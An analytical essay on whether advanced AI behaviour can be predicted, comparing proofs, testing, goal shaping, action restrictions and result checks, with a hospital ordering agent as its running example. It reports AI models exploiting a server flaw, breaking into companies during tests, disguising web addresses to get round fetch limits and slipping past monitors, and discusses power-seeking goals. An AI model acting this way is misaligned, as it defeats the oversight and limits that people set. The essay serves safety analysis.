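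In Amin's example, a program changes the language so that (2 3 4), which normally means nothing, multiplies the three numbers and gives 24. The checker accepts this change because (+ 1 2) still gives 3, but it refuses one that would double every numerical result. Either a person or a language model can propose a change, and nobody needs to trust the proposer.

The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only if a checking stage one level up approves the new rules. This resembles the sequence of systems from T₇ down to T₀, except that trust comes from the level above. The method still depends on Lean, which the agent can't alter, and it guarantees only that old programs keep working. A change that meets this guarantee might still do something harmful in a case that no existing program covers.

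Developers of self-modifying agents already have to protect the program that checks the agents' work. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own code while trying to prove theorems. The agents can change code next to the code that scores them, so the researchers trust none of their reports of success. A fixed checker rechecks every proof, confirms that it proves the assigned theorem, and reverts or rejects any tampering with its own files.

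*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers fixed checkers that have bounded resources and never reject correct behaviour. It proves that, for a wide range of properties, no such checker can guarantee that a system it approves will stay correct for all time while the system keeps changing. Like Turing's theorem, this result doesn't settle whether any particular system will go wrong.

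### Testing instead of proving

Most AI developers test their models instead of proving what they will do. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard objected to proof-based agents because AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. An agent that proves something about the outside world must also start from assumptions about how likely different worlds are. Those assumptions are arbitrary, so the proof is no more reliable than a statistical estimate.

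This objection holds for the dam, because a proof that the town will stay dry is only as good as its model of the river. Fallenstein and Soares accept that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but expect an AI to use it to reason about its successors' code when it needs very high confidence. Their reply is weaker for language models, whose behaviour depends far more on billions of numbers set by training than on the code that runs them.

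Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* gives another reason to doubt that an AI needs a special theory of trust to create a successor. An AI that is as good as people at estimating things will not predictably overestimate or underestimate the value of creating a successor, so it will weigh that decision about as well as any other.

Soares and Fallenstein reply that tests can miss what a system will do outside them. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a program evolve a circuit to produce a regular, repeating signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would not have produced this solution, so tests in that simulation would not have revealed it.

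Greater capability can widen the gap. Claude Mythos Preview got around an obstacle by finding a flaw in a university's server. A less capable model that was just as willing to exploit flaws might have found none and so left a clean record. Someone who relied on that record would have wrongly credited the model with restraint and expected the same from its successor.

Developers can and do test the stronger model itself, but they have to run it before they know whether running it is safe. Anthropic's models broke into real companies during tests.

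Small risks also add up over a long series of rewrites, as they do over many queries. To keep the total risk of a disastrous flaw below 1% over 1,000 rewrites, each rewrite's risk has to be about one in 100,000. If such a flaw caused a failure in only one test in 100,000, we would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching it. We would have to repeat the tests after each rewrite unless we had some reason to think the old results still applied.

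An AI that estimated these risks accurately would notice the total risk and refuse most of the rewrites, as the sceptical argument on Arbital implies. But it would be estimating the risks of systems more capable than any it had observed. Demski and colleagues add that an agent can't fully learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because some of the consequences will always lie in the future.

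## What unpredictability implies for alignment

A proof about a smarter agent covers only part of what the agent does, and a test can miss a rare failure. Most writers in this debate accept both limits, but they disagree about how designers should respond.

### Perfect safety and tolerable risk

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". He adds that we can still aim for safer AI, because we can make some predictions about the systems we design.

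His proof shows only that people can't foresee every decision of a superintelligence, so the impossibility doesn't follow from it. If all the actions open to an agent were harmless, it would be safe even if nobody knew which of them it would choose. A chess program that can only move pieces on a screen comes close to this. The conclusion is more plausible for an agent with many powerful options, because people don't know which of those options are harmful.

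The advice to aim for safer AI is hard to apply without a standard for what is safe enough. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) proposes that an agent's behaviour should be "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects. Minai thinks we should expect no more of a general AI than of well-behaved people and trained animals.

If an agent takes a billion actions a day and 99.9999% of them are acceptable, it takes a thousand unacceptable ones a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the worst of them are. We accept imperfect behaviour in dogs because a dog can do only limited harm. But Minai expects a general AI to out-think people and to keep learning for so long that its original training might wear off, so the harm from its worst actions might have no comparable limit.

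Yampolskiy also quotes the lawyer Yavar Bathaee, who argues that the law can hardly encourage or deter effects that nobody can foresee. English and American courts partly address this problem by generally making anyone who keeps a tiger pay for the injuries it causes, even if the owner took every precaution. The owner therefore has a reason to build a stronger cage, or not to keep a tiger, even though nobody can predict what the tiger will do. The rule works only if the owner can pay, and Bathaee worries that people who use AI systems may impose costs they could never cover.

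### Rules, surprises and usefulness

The post *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* reprints a 2023 exchange in which the podcaster Joe Walker asked Wolfram whether computational irreducibility makes a mathematical definition of alignment impossible. Wolfram agreed that it does. He said that if we ask AIs to behave as people do, we will get people's faults, and if we ask them to behave as people aspire to, we find that different people and cultures aspire to different things. He also made an argument about computation, that however carefully we write laws for AIs, there will always be something unexpected that "spurts out".

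Disagreement about values matters less in the worst cases. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replies to a similar argument that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly without catastrophe. A dilemma has good arguments on both sides, so whether the human race should survive is not a dilemma. Designers could therefore agree on a few prohibitions while disagreeing about much else. A reader of the Wolfram interview adds that rights and property already settle most everyday conflicts with little effort, by giving each person an area of control and requiring consent for anything outside it.

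The computational part of Wolfram's answer is more serious, because it would apply even if everyone agreed on the rules. For example, he hesitated to let ChatGPT write code to run on his own computer, because the code might log into his accounts or send emails. If he forbade the code to change any file, it could no longer do many of the things he wanted. Wolfram wrote more generally in his July 2026 essay that if we could completely foresee what a program will do, we would have no reason to run it.

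Minai describes a similar trade-off between what he calls safety attributes, such as obedience and honesty, and performance attributes, such as autonomy and creativity. A robot in a nursing home would need creativity to cope with an emergency, but that creativity would also let it deceive the staff.

The trade-off is less severe than the file example suggests, because a designer can choose something between all files and none. For example, a program that sorts 2,000 holiday photographs can work on a copy of the folder, on a computer with no network connection. You can't foresee where it will put each photograph, but the worst it is likely to do is spoil the copy, and it is nearly as useful as it would be without these restrictions. This is harder to arrange when the task is to act on the outside world. An assistant that answers your email has to send messages to real people, and you can't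 test the effects on a copy first.

Wolfram suggested a framework of a couple of hundred principles from which people could choose, such as "An AI must always have an owner." Readers of the interview objected that the criticism he had just made also applies to this framework, and that the framework doesn't explain how to make an AI follow the chosen principles. He partly anticipated the first objection by imagining people carrying placards a few years later to demand the removal of principle 34. Revising the rules after each surprise is reasonable if people survive and can still change the rules.

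A long record of good behaviour doesn't rule out later surprises. Prime numbers above 3 leave a remainder of either 1 or 2 when divided by 3. Wolfram notes that as you count up through them, those that leave 2 seem to stay ahead of those that leave 1, until the lead changes at the 23,338,590,792nd prime. He has found that the best protection against such surprises in programs is to look at what a program does as it runs. But he thinks this will be very hard with neural networks, because training rarely produces a mechanism that people can understand.

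### When a capable agent has the wrong goal

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much darker conclusion from their view that a smarter AI is more certain to reach its goal. This is good if we share the goal. Otherwise we should expect the AI to get what it wants at our expense, and we can't prepare because we don't know which move to guard against, just as a chess player can't beat Stockfish by studying one particular attack.

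The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needs some reason to think that a wrong goal would be harmful to support the conclusion in its title. Bostrom gave two, which Quanta Magazine summarises. The first is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so becoming more intelligent would not by itself make an AI share our goals. The second is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek survival and resources. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible.

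As agents become more capable, the main danger shifts from accidents to agents achieving wrong goals. Suppose developers have a 10% chance of giving an agent a wrong goal. A weak agent with the right goal causes a serious accident 5% of the time, and a weak agent with a wrong goal achieves that goal 1% of the time. For a strong agent, the accident rate is 0.1% and the rate of achieving a wrong goal is 90%.

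| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right goal, serious accident | 90% × 5% = 4.5% | 90% × 0.1% = 0.09% |
| Wrong goal, and the agent achieves it | 10% × 1% = 0.1% | 10% × 90% = 9% |
| Total risk | 4.6% | 9.1% |

The strong agent has far fewer accidents, so it would seem much safer in ordinary use, but the total risk has doubled. Developers who measured only accidents would think they were making progress.

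I made up these figures to show how the argument works, and each real one is in dispute.

The *Hot Mess* experiments suggest that models often fail inconsistently instead of steadily pursuing a wrong goal, which would lower the 90%. KataGo lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat, so a strong agent may have weaknesses that people could exploit. The argument shows that mistakes about goals matter more as agents improve, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce such mistakes, and nobody has measured that.

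### Wolfram and Yudkowsky in conversation

In November 2024 Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed these questions for four hours on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. Neither thinks that people could foresee every step an advanced AI takes. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) reports that they found common ground only by the fourth hour, and that Wolfram has long been used to the idea of facing computers smarter than he is and thinks the universe is smarter than he is too.

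Much of the early discussion was about words. According to a listener's account, *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, Wolfram kept asking what it means for a machine to "want" something, while Yudkowsky was trying to discuss whether everyone would die. According to MIRI (2025), Yudkowsky dislikes even the phrase "AI risk" because he thinks nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth.

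Wolfram also argued that an AI might have an entirely alien but valid conception of physics and still seem to us to obey our physics. The listener replies that we can then describe the AI's effects in our terms, including whether we survive them.

Wolfram and Yudkowsky eventually disagreed about what would happen if an AI had unintended goals. Wolfram accepted that training would probably leave an AI with at least one such goal, and considered what would follow if it were an arbitrary one from the space of all possible goals. The listener compares his intuition to mollusc shells, where every possible shape occurs somewhere in nature. On this view, unintended goals would lead to many different results, and we would have no particular reason to expect most of them to be deadly. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable agent would kill us in the course of pursuing almost any such goal.

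Which intuition is better depends on how many goals give an agent a reason to seek control over everything else. The listener doubted that most do. A commenter gave the example of an AI whose task requires decades of scientific progress. Nuclear war might interrupt the work, so the AI would have a reason to prevent one. Governments could rebuild any weapons it disabled, and the power to stop them permanently would be close to the power to rule the world. A modest goal can therefore become dangerous if the agent insists on near-certainty over a long period. An agent that is content with a 95% chance of success, or whose task takes only a few days, has much less reason to seek that much power.

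The comparison with shells also leaves out power. Many kinds of shell coexist because no snail can change the sea to suit itself.

### Relying on many different AIs

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) argues that full alignment is mathematically impossible and that we should instead rely on many AIs with different goals. One agent might maximise overall welfare, another follow strict rules and another seek the truth. People would side with whichever agents best served human interests, and competition would keep any one agent from dominating.

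The Supplementary Information of *Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* proves that no method can tell, for every agent, whether its answers will settle. For any program, the proof constructs an agent that simulates it, and the agent's answers settle if the program stops and keep changing if it doesn't. A method that worked for every agent would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

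But whether an agent's answers settle does not determine whether it is aligned. An agent that tells the time is harmless even though its answers keep changing, and an agent that always recommends the same poison is harmful even though its answer has settled. The result, like Turing's theorem, also leaves designers free to choose agents they can analyse. The group claims that steering an AI is impossible for the same reason. If so, their own proposal would fail, because it depends on people and friendly AIs steering other AIs.

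The group tested the proposal in ten debates on ethical questions such as euthanasia. In one setup, a person provoked commercial models such as ChatGPT. In the other, the group instructed two open models to provoke other open models with extreme arguments. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), the version published in *PNAS Nexus*, analyses 1,029 comments. The commercial models rarely changed their opinions, while the open ones often did and expressed a wider range of views. The group takes this variety as a sign of resilience.

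The debates are weak evidence that AI agents would stop one another from doing harm, because no agent in them had to. Two subversive models easily swayed the others, which could equally mean that one harmful AI would win allies. The measure of opinion change also gives 60% of its weight to the emotional tone and complexity of the text, which can change while the opinion stays the same.

The group's main argument for safety is that the chance of all the agents turning harmful falls exponentially as their number grows, which assumes that the agents are independent. If five systems each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, they all fail together once in 100,000 cases. But if they share a flaw that makes all five fail 5% of the time, such as a mistaken belief learned from the same training data, they fail together at least 5,000 times as often, and adding more systems with the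 same flaw can't bring the rate below 5%.

The table compares the two situations. In both, each system fails 10% of the time overall.

| Event | Independent failures | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All five fail | 0.001% | 5% |
| At least three fail | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| At least one fails | 41% | 28% |

The last row matters if a single harmful system can do irreversible damage before the others stop it. Each additional system then adds to the danger, and independence increases it further. The proposal therefore needs both systems that fail independently and a world in which the good systems can restrain the harmful ones.

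Current language models do not fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. If that pattern continues, models' errors may become less independent as the models improve.

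Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of the models' agreement is error.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a small sample, that GPT-4.1 and Claude models, which come from different companies, sometimes gave the same confident wrong answer. Wrong answers on a test are very different from harmful goals, and nobody knows whether models share dispositions as often as they share mistakes. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves suggest that their models may have behaved alike because of shared biases in their training data.

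### What a designer can do with each prediction

Whichever of these views designers hold, they have to decide how to use the predictions they can make. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to order its medicines. A probability forecast would help the hospital decide how closely to supervise the agent, without anyone needing to predict every order. If one order in 100,000 is dangerous and the agent places 200 a day, the hospital should expect a dangerous order about every 500 days.

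| What the designer does | Prediction it relies on | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes the goal | The outcome | An agent that really has the intended goal | Hidden goals and harmful side effects |
| Proves a limited property | Something that is true of everything the system does | An exact statement and a system simple enough to analyse | The statement omits something important |
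| Restricts the actions | What the agent can't do next | A barrier that the agent can't get around | Loopholes next to the forbidden actions |
| Checks the results | None about how the agent works | A judge who can recognise a bad result in time | Results nobody can judge and harm nobody can undo |

### Shaping the goal

If the agent's goal is to keep every medicine in stock, it will find ways to deal with strikes and shortages that its designers never imagined. This is the only one of the four methods that works better as the agent becomes more capable, provided that the agent really has the goal. The hospital can't be sure that it does from the agent's behaviour, because an agent that only wanted to pass inspections would act the same way until the inspections stopped.

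The result can also be bad even when the forecast is correct. The agent might fill the shelves by buying up the whole region's supply, leaving other hospitals with nothing. Minai argues that no human can specify an objective completely enough to exclude every harmful possibility, and that a useful agent must work out its own methods. Adding an instruction not to leave other hospitals short would address only one side effect. An agent that cared about patients everywhere would avoid this one and many others that nobody had thought of, but no one yet knows how to reliably give an agent such concern.

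### Proving a limited property

The hospital might want proof that the agent will never spend more than £50,000 in a day. Proving this about a neural network would be extremely hard. But engineers could route the agent's payments through a short ordinary program that adds up the day's spending and refuses any payment that would exceed the limit. They could prove that this program works, and the proof would hold however clever the agent was. It would also hold if the agent rewrote itself, so nobody would have to solve the problem that Löb's theorem creates for agents that must vouch for their successors. The limit would be secure only if the agent had no way to alter the program or to pay by other means.

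A proof guarantees only the statement it proves, so an agent proven to respect a spending limit could still order on credit or spend £50,000 a day on the wrong medicines. Wolfram notes that formal proofs are typically easy to check, but that people can make mistakes when they translate what they mean into a formal statement. A spending limit is easy to state formally, but nobody has an exact definition of harm to a patient that would cover every case.

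### Restricting the actions

Restricting an agent lets us rule out some actions even when we can't predict which one it will take. Forbidding particular actions works poorly against a capable agent, because other actions often have much the same effect. If the hospital bans orders from an unreliable supplier, the agent could buy the same goods through a wholesaler. In the cases Anthropic reported in October 2026, Claude models similarly disguised web addresses to get around limits on fetching pages. Such restrictions fail if the agent finds even one alternative that the designers missed.

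A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because actions that nobody thought of stay unavailable. A reader of the Wolfram interview recommends object-capability security, in which a program can use only what it has specific permission to use. The ordering agent might have permission only to send orders to five named suppliers. But a series of harmless steps can still have a harmful result, and fifty permitted actions make about 100 million billion different sequences of ten.

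The designers could go further and restrict the agent to giving advice. The listener who wrote about the 2024 conversation thinks this changes little if people do whatever the agent recommends, because the agent then acts through them. This restriction adds safety only if someone can judge the advice before following it.

### Checking the results

We can check an agent's result without predicting how the agent will reach it, and checking a result can be much easier than finding it. Solving a large 3-SAT puzzle can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the list of conditions once. Most theorists believe that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it (this is the P versus NP problem). The computer-checked proofs of 2026 let mathematicians rely on results that they had no way to foresee.

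The advantage is smaller when the question is whether something is absent. One working setting is enough to prove that a puzzle has a solution, but proving that it has none means ruling out every setting. Many safety questions are like this, such as whether a program has no hidden flaws or a plan has no harmful side effects.

Most results outside mathematics have no proof checker. The hospital can count the boxes on its shelves in an hour, but it can't easily check the agent's claim that a cheaper substitute is just as good if the harm would take ten years to appear. Checking results also comes too late when nobody can undo the harm. The hospital could review each plan before the agent acts on it, but people would have to predict the plan's consequences to judge it. That is still easier than predicting the agent, because they only have to consider one written plan.

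An imperfect check becomes less trustworthy as the task gets harder. Suppose a check passes every good result and 1% of bad ones.

| Share of the agent's attempts that are good | Share of the passed results that are bad |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

If the agent keeps trying until a result passes the check, most of the results the hospital receives on the hardest tasks will be bad, even though all of them passed.

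Using another AI as the judge brings back the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong wherever it was mistaken. An overseer less capable than the agent may misjudge it in the same way. But the judge only compared answers with its own, and an overseer who can follow the agent's reasoning may do better.

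The four methods fail under different conditions, so a careful designer would combine them, but this helps only to the extent that the methods are independent of one another. The monitors that Anthropic tested missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the agent's own reasoning, and so were not independent of the agent.
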